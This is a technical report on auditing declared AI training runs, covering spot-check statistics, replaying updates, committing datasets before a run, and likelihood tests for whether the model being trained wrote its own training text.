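A network with $N$ weights needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations to process a token, one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because it computes gradients for the activations as well as the weights. Generating a token therefore takes about $2N$ operations and training on it about $6N$. For a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ counts only the weights that process each token. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) used a model with 6 billion active weights per token. The rule gives 36 billion operations per trained token, and the paper's detailed count, which includes attention, was 40 billion.

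A program that generates each token once and trains on it once would thus use only a quarter of its operations for generation. Yet generation usually takes most of the GPU time, mainly because a GPU has to read the weights from memory again for every token it writes. *PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of this for a 30-billion-parameter coding agent. In one interval, 97% of the tokens were text the model only had to read, such as prompts and tool replies, and these took 26% of the time. Writing the other 3% took 74% of the time, about 80 times as long per token.

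Longer rollouts increase generation time more than training time. In tests reported in *Libra* (2026), lengthening rollouts from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens raised generation time from 30 to 2,850 seconds and training time from 135 to 527 seconds. Generation's share of the combined time rose from 18% to 84%.

Discarded rollouts add to the work of spot-checking. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that, like INTELLECT-2, learned only from groups of rollouts with unequal rewards. In some steps, the program generated up to 5.7 times as many rollouts as the batch needed.

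Agents also spend time waiting for their environments. According to *AgentCgroup* (2026), the model's reasoning took only 40 to 45% of the time spent on coding tasks, and starting the sandbox and running tools took the rest. At any moment in Yao and He's live run, about a third of the open sessions were waiting for a command to finish.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as many operations for generation as for training, and elsewhere put the ratio at roughly 4 to 1. By the rule above, a ratio of 4.5 would mean 13.5 generated tokens per trained token. Discarded rollouts alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the reported ratio may partly reflect the capacity of the contributors' GPUs.

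Generation does not always use most of the compute. *psRL* (Yu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that branch a rollout partway through or turn each of its steps into a separate training example. These methods produce far more training data from the same generated text, so updates took up to 40 to 58% of the running time. Three projects that trained agents, *Qwen-CUA* (2026), *Maco-RL* (2026) and *SCALECUA* (2026), assigned at least as many chips to training as to generation.

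| Run or test | Task | What the share measures | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | Mathematics and code | Operations, as reported | 80–82% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Coding agent | Time, with four times as many GPUs for generation as for training | 82% |
| Yao and He | Coding agent | GPUs | 75% |
| Gao and colleagues | Text-based games | Time | Over 70% |
| Yu and colleagues, ordinary rollouts | Several agents | Time | 53–72% |
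| *Qwen-CUA* | Computer use | GPUs | 50% |
| *Maco-RL* | Mixed agent tasks | Chips | 33–38% |
| *SCALECUA* | Computer use | GPUs | 25% |

### Three ways to audit one step

Suppose a step has 512 rollouts of 8,000 tokens each, about 4.1 million tokens in all, and generating them takes four times as much GPU time as the update. If a single pass over the finished text uses the GPU as efficiently as the update does, it takes a third of the update's time, because it needs $2N$ operations per token instead of $6N$. The table gives the GPU time for three audits as a share of the original step's GPU time.

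| Audit | Operations | GPU time | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate all rollouts | 25% | 80% | Whether the declared policy produces exactly this text |
| Single pass over all rollouts | 25% | 7% | Whether the text fits the policy and the seed, within a tolerance |
| Single pass over 20 rollouts, plus replay of the update | 76% | 20% | The same for 20 rollouts, and whether the new weights follow from the recorded data |

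Regeneration takes slightly longer than the table suggests, since Xin and colleagues needed 9 to 19% more time to generate text reproducibly than to generate it with standard software. The figure for the single pass depends heavily on the hardware. It would be 16 to 27% instead of 7% with the three- to fivefold speed-up that Karvonen and colleagues reported.

Replaying the update takes nearly all the compute in the third audit, so checking only 20 rollouts instead of all 512 saves very little. The verifier can check all 512 using the replay's forward pass, unless an older version of the policy generated them. A sensible plan is to replay a few updates in full and spread checks of single rollouts, which take little compute, over the rest of the run.

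### How many rollouts to check

Let $f$ be the share of false rollouts in the run. A rollout picked at random is genuine with probability $1-f$, and $k$ of them are all genuine with probability $(1-f)^k$. The chance that the sample contains at least one false rollout is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^k$$

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one false rollout, the verifier has to check about $k = 3/f$ rollouts chosen at random, where $f$ is the fraction that are false. If 1% of the rollouts are false, it has to check about 300, and if 0.1% are false, about 3,000.

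A run of 1,000 steps like the one above has 512,000 rollouts, so a sample of 3,000 is 0.6% of them. A single pass over the sample takes about as much GPU time as two updates, or 0.04% of the run's total. INTELLECT-2's validators also checked only random subsets of the submitted rollouts, and usually finished within a minute.

The number of spot-checks needed to detect a given fraction of false records doesn't grow with the size of the run. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) make this point about recorded data-centre traffic in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that generated over 100 million rollouts on about 10,500 GPUs in four weeks, or about 4 minutes of GPU time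 per rollout, including training. Even if a verifier had to repeat all the work behind 3,000 average rollouts, it would need about 200 GPU-hours, compared with 7 million for the run.

However, 0.1% of 100 million rollouts is 100,000. If a developer needs only 500 false rollouts to teach a model something, they are harder to find in a long run than in a short one. An auditor would have to check about 600,000 of 100 million rollouts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 500.

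The formula also assumes that the check detects every false rollout in the sample. If it detects only half of them, the verifier needs twice as many checks. If a tolerance-based test also flags 1% of genuine rollouts, a sample of 3,000 will produce about 30 false alarms. The verifier can regenerate those 30 exactly, which takes little compute.

After the prover has committed to the record, the verifier should sample from the prompts and seeds that the protocol assigned, rather than from the rollouts the prover submitted. A prover who left out an unwelcome rollout would then have nothing to show if the verifier asked for it.

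### One false update in a thousand

Suppose now that every recorded rollout is genuine, but the developer falsified one of the 1,000 updates. Checking even all the rollouts can't reveal this. The verifier has to replay the false update itself, and if it picks $k$ different updates at random, its chance of including that one is $k/1000$. For a 95% chance, it has to replay 950 of the 1,000 updates, which in the example would take 19% of the run's GPU time and 71% of its operations.

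The verifier can look for suspicious updates without replaying them, by subtracting each version of the weights from the next. If a developer passed off a whole secret training run as one update, the weights would change far more than in a normal step. In one step of Adam, a widely used optimizer, a weight normally moves by no more than about the learning rate, which was 0.0000003 for INTELLECT-2.

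The verifier should base the threshold on neighbouring steps, because the size of honest updates can drift. In experiments by Jaghouar and colleagues, gradients grew slowly during training, especially in larger models. The verifier also needs to replay some steps at random, since Fang and colleagues showed that a forger can exploit a rule that selects only the largest updates.

A developer who wants to avoid large jumps has to split the secret training into many false updates of ordinary size. If there are $m$ of them among $T$ steps, and the verifier replays $k$ steps at random, it finds at least one with a probability of about

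$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{T}\right)^m$$

In the earlier example, a developer needed 44 steps to raise the share of flattering answers from 25% to 75%. If the developer hid the same training in 44 false updates, 50 random replays, which take 1% of the run's GPU time, would have a 90% chance of catching at least one. With only one false update, the chance would be 5%, but the share would rise only to about 26%. Spot-checks therefore offer more reassurance about behaviour that takes many steps to train than about anything a model can learn in one or two.

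Exact replay catches any false update that the verifier replays, but it doesn't make the verifier more likely to pick a rare one. Replaying a few long segments instead of many single steps doesn't help either, because the chance of picking a false update still depends on the total number of steps replayed.

### Keeping every version of the weights

A random sample of 3,000 rollouts from the example will include text from about 950 of the 1,000 versions of the policy. The verifier needs all 950 versions to check the sample, so the prover can't save only a few. The text is easy to store, since all 4.1 billion tokens fit into about 16 gigabytes.

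Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one copy of the weights takes about 810 gigabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters. Keeping all 1,000 versions would take 810 terabytes. They propose a rolling window that holds the weights from each of the most recent steps, which takes 81 terabytes for 100 steps. The auditor would have to request a version before the developer deletes it, or the developer would have to recreate it by exact replay from a permanent checkpoint. INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept only the last five versions, so nobody could have used them to audit the run afterwards.

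Recreating versions saves less than it might seem, because replay also needs the optimizer's state. With Adam, the 32-bit weights and two running averages take 12 bytes per parameter, or about 4.9 terabytes for this model. Saving a checkpoint every 20 steps adds up to about 240 terabytes. The verifier still has to replay about ten updates, on average, to reach a given version. To reach 950 versions, it would have to repeat nearly all the updates in the run.

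The verifier could reduce this work by checking 60 rollouts from each of 50 steps. The sample would still contain 3,000 rollouts and would work about as well if the false rollouts were spread evenly over the run. But if all 512 rollouts of a single step were false and the rest genuine, the chance of finding any of them would fall from 95% to 5%.

Storing only the differences between versions looks more promising. Gao and colleagues found that more than 95% of the stored weights stayed exactly the same from one version to the next in their reinforcement learning runs. If each changed weight takes 3 bytes (2 for its new value and 1 for its distance from the previous changed weight), a step would need at most about 61 gigabytes, and the whole run at most about 61 terabytes. Gao's team tested models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, so the saving may differ at 405 billion. The differences also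 leave out the optimizer's state, so the prover would still need some full checkpoints to replay updates.

### Running the environments again

A single pass can't show that a command returned the recorded reply, so the verifier also has to rerun the tools. For the coding tasks in *AgentCgroup*, rerunning them would still take more than half of the original time.

*Qwen-CUA* used 512 GPUs and up to 2,000 simultaneous environments to train an agent to operate a computer. The run took about five days, or 61,440 GPU-hours. If three quarters of the environments were in use throughout, they ran for about 180,000 hours. Repeating 0.6% of those hours would take roughly 1,000 environment-hours, while a single pass over the same share of the text would take about 60 GPU-hours. An environment-hour is probably much cheaper than a GPU-hour, but the verifier can't avoid the environment time by checking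 the text more efficiently.

A verifier that only needs to check the rewards can skip most of this work. In the coding runs described in *Sandman* (2026), the training program copies an agent's finished changes into a fresh sandbox and runs the tests there. A verifier can repeat this step without rerunning the agent's session. To check the recorded replies as well, it has to rerun the whole session. It should isolate the sandbox well, because the code comes from a developer it does not trust. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that more strongly isolated sandboxes take longer to start and get ready than lightweight containers.

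## Committing the dataset before the run

Requiring developers to commit to all training data in advance protects fixed-data training against forgery. On-policy reinforcement learning cannot meet this requirement, so a verifier can use it to rule out such training. If a developer hashed all its training text before the first update, no later version of the model can have written any of it. A proof of ordinary supervised training would then also prove that the run was not on-policy.

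### Four premises

Call the starting weights $W_0$ and the versions that the run creates $W_1, W_2, \ldots$ The claim is that no training text is a sample from $W_1$ or any later version. It follows from four premises:

1. The hash binds the developer to the exact text.
2. The developer published the hash before the first update, and someone outside its control recorded the time.
3. Every update in the run used only the committed text.
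4. The training code generated no targets (the tokens that the model learns to produce) of its own.

Standard hash functions are strong enough, but the hash has to cover the finished text. If sampling repeats exactly, a hash of the prompts, code, seeds and starting weights also fixes every rollout before any has been generated. A hash of a program that will produce the data has the same flaw. The verifier should therefore open random entries of the commitment and check that each contains complete text.

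In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes its commitment on a public ledger, which dates it independently. The date shows that the data existed by then, but not that training started afterwards. A developer could do reinforcement learning in secret, save the rollouts, commit to them and then declare a training run on the same text. If the declared run used the original order and advantages, and every operation repeated exactly, it would pass through the same weights as the secret run, so every batch would be on-policy.

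Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the seed that sets the data order from a hash of the complete dataset. Nobody can know the order until the last rollout exists, so the declared run has to take the rollouts in a different order from the secret run, and the weights of the two runs soon diverge. A random value that the verifier issues after the commitment would also work. Either way, the verifier has to confirm that the run followed the prescribed order. The memorization test can check this without replay, but it identifies only the segment an example belongs to, so the developer has to save at least two checkpoints per pass over the data.

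The developer may still get much of what it wanted despite the shuffling. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) studied how much fine-tuning on one task damages a model's other abilities, and found that supervised training on text saved from a reinforcement learning run reduced the damage.

A developer could train on uncommitted data by alternating committed batches with secret batches of rollouts. The size of the weight changes may not reveal this, because if every segment contains secret batches, all the changes are larger and none stands out. The verifier therefore has to replay some segments at random, even when nothing looks suspicious.

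**No targets from the code.** If the developer splits its code into separate functions, as Baker and colleagues propose, the verifier can isolate each one, so a separate sampler cannot insert text into a batch. Reinforcement learning code can have the same structure, so a stricter test is to replay segments with the verifier's own supervised training program, which contains no sampling. If that program reproduces the checkpoints, it hardly matters what else the developer's code could have done.

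### Committed prompts, uncommitted answers

The last premise matters most when a developer commits to its prompts and lets the model answer them during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its original form uses pairs collected beforehand. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an online form in which the current policy generates several answers to each prompt at every step. A reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a new pair.

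In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to follow instructions using only 1,000 prompts. The run had 1,500 updates with 32 prompts each, so an online version needs 48,000 pairs of answers. A developer that hashed only the prompt file could truthfully say that its dataset never changed, but the hash would cover none of those answers. A rule should therefore require a commitment to every token that enters the loss, as a target or as context.

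### Rewards in fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, the developer trains on episodes it recorded earlier. Suppose a company has a year of conversations between customers and a support agent, each marked 1 if the agent solved the problem and 0 if not. The company can hash the whole archive before training, and all four premises hold. The training can still reward the agent for outcomes.

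This is possible because the gradient of the expected reward is a likelihood gradient with the reward as a weight. For answers $y$ with rewards $r(y)$,

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets this beside the gradient of supervised fine-tuning:

$$\text{reinforcement learning:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] \qquad\quad \text{supervised:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

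The commitment forces the text to come from a fixed dataset $D$ instead of the current policy $\pi$. A developer can still keep the factor $r(y)$ while drawing $y$ from $D$.

Suppose the policy answers correctly with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and an answer earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The on-policy gradient with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. If the developer sampled its log when $p$ was 0.25, a quarter of the recorded answers are correct, and the gradient from the log is $0.25(1-p)$. Both gradients are 0.1875 when $p$ is 0.25. When $p$ reaches 0.5, the on-policy gradient is 0.25 and the gradient from the log is 0.125. Training on the log still raises the probability of correct answers, but more slowly than on-policy training does.

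DPO on fixed pairs is a less obvious case, because it has no explicit reward. Lanchantin and colleagues derive its loss from the aim of maximizing reward while staying close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}$$

Here $y_c$ is the preferred answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $\beta$ a constant, and $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. A gradient step moves the weights along

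$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_c) - \nabla\log\pi(y_r)\big)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a policy initially equal to the reference, the preferred answer starts with a coefficient of +0.05 and the rejected one with −0.05. Both move toward zero as the policy learns the preference, reaching about ±0.012 when $m$ is 2. The signs are the same as in GRPO.

The verifier has to inspect the loss code as well as the data. DPO needs a reference policy and subtracts one answer's log-probability from another's. Other offline methods use a column of rewards. A rule could allow only the ordinary supervised loss, which gives every target token the same positive weight.

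A developer can move the reward from the code into the dataset. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, for example, drops the failures before training, so its loss code contains no reward term. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that removing the episodes with negative rewards turns the reward-weighted objective into the ordinary supervised loss on a reweighted dataset. A developer can also imitate a reward of 3 by including an episode three times. The supervised loss can't directly lower the probability of a bad answer, however. To find out whether a developer filtered by outcome, the verifier has to ask where the examples came from and what the developer left out.

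### Many short runs

A developer that is not allowed to sample during a run can sample between runs. It generates a dataset with the current model, commits to the dataset, trains on it, and repeats the process with the new model. Every run satisfies the four premises. If each run has only one update, its data come from exactly the weights being updated, so the series as a whole is strictly on-policy. Such a series could reproduce the *DeepSeekMath* procedure of one update per round of sampling, with a hash added before each update.

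Longer runs make the data older, but Lanchantin and colleagues found that this reduces performance surprisingly little. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and varied how often the model that writes the answers received the latest weights. Math500 measures accuracy on mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge, here GPT-4, prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed competitor.

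| Updates between refreshes | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Never refreshed | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | Too unstable |
| 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| 5 | Not tested | 78.7 |
| 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 |

On mathematics, a minimum run length of 100 updates would not have hurt the developer's results. On instruction following, refreshing every 10 updates performs almost as well as refreshing at every update, and it divides the 1,500 updates into 150 short runs.

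An even longer interval can work with a different loss. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) tried to match DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter programming model trained for 650 steps with a version of GRPO. They started from the same base model and sampled eight answers to every prompt in DeepCoder's training set. They dropped the prompts for which no sampled answer was correct and trained on the rest for one pass, about 400 updates. They then sampled new answers to 4,000 of the prompts from the resulting model and trained on those answers for four more passes.

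With just these two fixed datasets, their model matched or slightly outperformed DeepCoder on 279 programming problems. It needed about 200,000 sampled answers, compared with 650,000 for DeepCoder. The comparison slightly favors the method, since the team could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score and used its own, lower measurement. Still, the result suggests that a minimum run length of a few hundred updates may not keep developers from getting the benefits of reinforcement learning.

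Plain supervised training in rounds has some of the same benefits. Chen and colleagues sampled new answers from the model at the start of each pass over the data and kept the correct ones. The model learned the target task at least about as well as it did from a larger model's answers, with little or no damage to its other abilities. When all the answers came from the initial model, the damage was severe. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that filtered self-training usually performs worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning, so a ban on special loss functions would make the rounds less effective.

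A minimum run length mainly makes repeated rounds more expensive. If every run needs at least 1,000 updates, 150 rounds take 150,000 updates instead of 1,500. A developer could fill the extra updates with harmless text, and a wealthy one might accept the expense. Independent timestamps allow a limit that money can't get around. If the verifier accepts one commitment a month for each family of models, 150 rounds take more than 12 years, though two rounds take only about a month.

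**A cap on rounds** has to track the text models generate as well as their weights. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains an agent to use a computer in several rounds of supervised training on its own successful episodes. Each round restarts from the same base model and adds the new episodes to the old ones. A verifier who traced only the weights would find a single run from the base model, however many rounds came before it, because the progress carries over through the data. The cap would therefore have to count how many times a model has been trained on model-generated text and then generated text for further training. Ordinary pre-training could violate a strict cap too, since the web already contains a lot of text by earlier models.

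A cap on rounds can limit a developer's gains, but it can't eliminate them. If the cap allowed only one round, the developer could still train offline on answers from the starting model. In Lanchantin's experiments, offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's improvement on Math500 and 46% on AlpacaEval. *CUA-Master* ends with online reinforcement learning, which its developers added to get past a plateau.

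### Why each batch must be large

Choi and colleagues' extension to datasets that arrive one after another uses a new seed for each. It works only if each dataset is large enough that nobody can find a desired order by brute force.

Suppose a program divides a dataset of 8 examples into two batches of 4, which it can do in only 70 ways. A forger who wants a particular division can add a space to one of the examples and hash the dataset again, repeating this until the division comes up, which takes about 70 attempts on average. With 64 examples in four batches of 16, there are about $7 \times 10^{35}$ divisions, far too many to search for a particular one. A forger may accept any of many similar divisions, so a safe dataset has to be larger still.

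Datasets must be much larger to rule out reinforcement learning than to prevent a search for a convenient order. The 64 examples last for four updates, and Lanchantin's results with a refresh every five updates were close to those of online training. For the exclusion argument, each dataset in the series counts as a separate run, because the model may have written it just before training on it. Each dataset therefore needs the same minimum length as a run in any other series of short runs, and Ritter's results suggest that this minimum is well over 400 updates.

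### The price for honest developers

Hashing the data costs almost nothing compared with training. The restrictions on how developers work are the real expense.

If developers had to commit the dataset before the run, they could no longer train on data that keep arriving, such as news or yesterday's conversations with users. They would have to collect the data, close the dataset and start a new run, and a long minimum run length would make them wait.

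Developers also could not change the data mixture in the middle of a run, as they may want to do by adding more code if a model turns out to be weak at programming. Letting them pick from a large committed pool would reopen the loophole, because the pool could contain 64 answers to every prompt and they could choose among them based on the current weights. A schedule fixed in advance is acceptable, and the seed scheme can handle repeated passes and a randomized curriculum. But according to Baker and colleagues, a fixed-order curriculum is only partly compatible with a random order.

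The biggest drawback is that the commitment also rules out reinforcement learning for permitted purposes. It can't distinguish a narrow mathematics tool from a general agent, so it excludes on-policy training for both. In one of Chen's experiments, supervised training on a larger model's answers raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on an arithmetic task by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its average accuracy on other tasks by 36.4. GRPO raised arithmetic accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on other tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers the theoretical explanation that supervised training reinforces only the strategies in the demonstrations, while reinforcement learning strengthens all the successful strategies the model already has. Supervised training is not always worse, since one of the paper's supervised models beat its reinforcement learning models on a test of difficult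 science questions.

A less burdensome regime would require developers to commit the dataset in advance only for runs they declare free of reinforcement learning. A developer with a permitted use for reinforcement learning would declare the run as such and hand over the fuller transcript it requires.

### What the commitment excludes

If the four premises hold, the run did not train on samples from any version of the model that it created. This rules out on-policy sampling within the run, except for the first update, which can use samples from $W_0$. The commitment does not rule out using rewards in the loss or to select data, training on text from another model that was trained by reinforcement learning, or applying reinforcement learning before or after the run.

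## Testing whether training text came from the model being trained

A developer who committed to nothing before the run can still claim that it trained only on ordinary text. If some of that text is rollouts, replaying the updates won't reveal it, because a gradient step doesn't depend on who wrote the batch. But the verifier can use the text and the checkpoint from which the step started to test whether that version of the model is likely to have written the text. This test has to rely on the model's probabilities alone, because text passed off as ordinary comes without the seed that would let the verifier check almost every token of a declared rollout.

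### Surprise and entropy

The surprise of a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has 4.6. Let $P$ be the model with the weights from just before the batch, and let the text $x$ have $n$ tokens. Its average surprise is

$$S = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

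The model's entropy is the surprise it would expect on average if it picked each token itself:

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v} P(v\mid x_{<i})\log P(v\mid x_{<i})$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model sampled the text, $S$ and $H$ differ only by chance. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that the difference approaches zero as the text gets longer, even though each token depends on all the earlier ones.

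Suppose that at every position the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The entropy of this distribution is 0.325 nats. If the model writes the text, it picks the second token 10% of the time, so the average surprise (negative log probability) per token is also about 0.325. If a human writes the text and picks the second token 30% of the time, the average is 0.765. Over 1,000 tokens, chance typically moves the model's own average by only about 0.02, so it can't plausibly explain the gap of 0.44.

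Surprise alone would be a poor test, because it varies with the content of the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a list of consecutive numbers is less surprising than a list of random numbers, even if the same model correctly sampled both. Subtracting the entropy largely corrects for this.

*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) attributes a text to the model if the text's average surprise $S$ and the model's entropy $H$ differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. It proves that false alarms and misses both become exponentially rarer as the text gets longer. The bound on false alarms assumes that text from any other source has an average surprise sufficiently far from the model's entropy. Some sources, such as a slightly different version of the same model, will violate this assumption.

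### The likelihood ratio

If the verifier has a particular alternative in mind, it can compare the two models directly. Let $Q$ be the alternative, such as the starting model or another company's model. The log-likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{Q(x_i\mid x_{<i})}$$

If $P$ wrote the text, it picked token $v$ at position $i$ with probability $P(v\mid x_{<i})$, so the expected contribution of that position is

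$$\sum_v P(v\mid x_{<i})\log\frac{P(v\mid x_{<i})}{Q(v\mid x_{<i})}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $Q$ from $P$, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero only if they are identical. If it averages $d$ nats per token, the expected ratio for the whole text is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\Lambda] = n\,d$$

Suppose the models differ by 0.02 nats per token. The expected log ratio over 1,000 tokens is then 20 nats, which would make the text about 485 million times as probable under $P$ as under $Q$. Suppose instead that the models are neighbouring versions in a training run and differ by only 0.0001 nats per token. The verifier then needs about 100,000 tokens, or 25 rollouts of 4,000 tokens, to expect 10 nats.

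The ratio also varies by chance. For two similar models, its variance is about twice its mean, so a verifier who picked the more probable model would be wrong about 0.1% of the time in the first case and 1.3% in the second. A higher threshold reduces false alarms. If $Q$ generated the text, the average of $P(x)/Q(x)$ is 1, so the probability that $\Lambda$ exceeds 20 nats is at most 1 in 485 million.

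A better test statistic cannot remove the need for long text. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) derives a miss rate that falls with text length $n$ as $e^{-nd}$.

Radvand and colleagues proved a matching limit for tokens drawn independently. Any test's false alarm and miss rates add up to at least $\tfrac12 e^{-nd}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the difference between the two models in nats per token. For a single rollout of 4,000 tokens and neighbouring versions 0.0001 nats apart, the sum is at least 34%. A verifier therefore needs a whole batch to identify the exact version. It needs far less text to show that the text came from some version of the model and not from a person.

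A positive ratio shows only that $P$ fits the text better than $Q$ does, not that $P$ generated it, so the verifier also needs to compare the text's average surprise under $P$ with $P$'s entropy. Suppose training on human-written text has lowered the average surprise of such text from 2.9 nats per token under the starting model to 2.6 under the current one. A new human-written text of 1,000 tokens then gives a ratio of about 300 nats in favour of the current model. If the current model's entropy on that text is 2.2 nats per token, the gap of 0.4 shows that the model did not generate it.

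### Only checkpoints from before the batch

The verifier must not use a checkpoint from after the batch, because ordinary training on a text makes that text more probable under the model, whoever wrote it. The memorization test of Choi and colleagues relies on this effect, but here it would mislead the verifier. Suppose an encyclopedia page has an average surprise of 2.60 nats per token before the update and 2.55 afterwards. Over 1,000 tokens, the log-likelihood ratio favours the later version by 50 nats, although neither version wrote the page.

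If the run passes over its data several times, the verifier needs a checkpoint from before the text's first use. If the prover saved checkpoints only every 1,000 steps, the nearest earlier one may differ noticeably from the version that would have written the text. The verifier can remove this difference by replaying the updates in between.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, constructed better alternative models to compare against when testing whether someone had used a particular model to write a text. They repeat the last part of the model's training, for example the last 1%, with the same data in a different order. The resulting copies have learned the same things as the original but differ in the details. If the text is more probable under the original than under the copies, the original or a model derived from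 it probably wrote the text. A few hundred tokens were enough for a reliable result.

A verifier could do the same with the stretch of training just before the suspicious batch. Better training would no longer explain a positive ratio, because the copies are as well trained as the original. If the original data order was random and the text is unrelated to that order, the original is no more likely to rank first than any copy. With 19 copies, it would rank first by chance 5% of the time. However, if each copy took 1% of the run's compute, testing one point in training would take 19%. Fine-tuning also usually changes a model less than pre-training does, so the copies may be more alike and the verifier may need more text to tell them apart.

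### What filtering changes

Developers often train only on successful rollouts, and one might expect this selection to disguise the source. It has very little effect. If a share $s$ of the model's answers succeed, the probabilities of all the successful answers add up to $s$. Among the answers that the developer keeps, each one's probability is therefore $P(x)/s$, and

$$\log P_{\text{kept}}(x) = \log P(x) + \log\frac1s$$

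The shift for the whole answer, whatever its length, is 1.4 nats at a success rate of 25% and 6.9 nats at a success rate of one in a thousand. A model that differs by 0.02 nats per token has an expected log ratio of 80 nats over 4,000 tokens.

The same formula limits how much selecting rollouts can reduce the test's reliability. If the test misses 0.1% of all rollouts, it misses at most 0.1%/$s$ of those the developer keeps, where $s$ is the success rate. At a success rate of 25%, that is 0.4%. Even the prover who freely picked 8 answers out of 64 to teach flattery can shift their combined log-likelihood by at most about 22 nats, the natural logarithm of the 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 answers from 64.

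The test also can't tell reinforcement learning from supervised training on selected samples, since both can use the same text. The verifier has to look at the loss code or replay the update to find out which one the developer used. It can detect selection by sampling new answers from the checkpoint and comparing their success rate with the transcript's. If the model solves a problem 25% of the time but all 20 answers in the transcript are correct, chance is not a plausible explanation.

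### Published tests

We found no published study that tested these statistics on the transcript of a real reinforcement learning run. The closest evidence comes from three related problems.

**Recognizing a model's text from its probabilities.** Radvand and colleagues gave four language models the first 30 tokens of news articles and Wikipedia passages and had each write 300 tokens. They attributed each text to the model that assigned it the highest probability. The false alarm rate never exceeded 2%. The test missed at most 4% of texts in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset. In the other two, both involving Llama 3, it missed 10% and 14%. The rival candidates for Llama 3's texts included its predecessor, Llama 2. Two checkpoints from one training run probably differ much less than Llama 2 and Llama 3 do.

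The same researchers used the gap between surprise and entropy to separate machine text from human text. With false alarms limited to 1%, they detected at least 90% of the machine texts in eight of nine combinations. The exception was a 32-billion-parameter model continuing Wikipedia passages, where they detected 72%. Factual text leaves a writer little choice, so people and models write it similarly. Mathematical solutions may be hard to tell apart for the same reason.

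*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark that can help show whether one model's output was used to train another. The watermark is a statistical pattern that the developer builds into a model's choice of words. The researchers had two watermarked models write up to 512 tokens for each of 40,000 prompts, then fine-tuned another model on the results. They detected the watermark in 79% and 81% of the new model's texts, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% for models trained on text without it. This helps developers trace their own output, but a developer who wanted to hide rollouts would leave the watermark out.

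Other methods need no watermark. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) identifies the teacher from patterns in the student's grammar, and *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces individual steps in a student's reasoning to the teacher or to the student's original model. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested whether more than 40 fine-tuned models descended from a known base model, by checking whether they gave higher probabilities to text that the base model had seen later in training. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had at most about a one in 100 million chance of showing so strong a correlation. All these studies trace the origins of a finished model or its output. A verifier with a transcript has an easier starting point because it already has the training text and the candidate author's weights.

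*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DIBA, a method for testing whether a developer used a particular prompt for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The model writes new answers each time, so there is no fixed answer to look for. DIBA instead samples eight answers to the prompt from the model before reinforcement learning and eight from the model afterwards. It measures how much the success rate and the model's probabilities have changed, and a classifier combines these measurements into a score.

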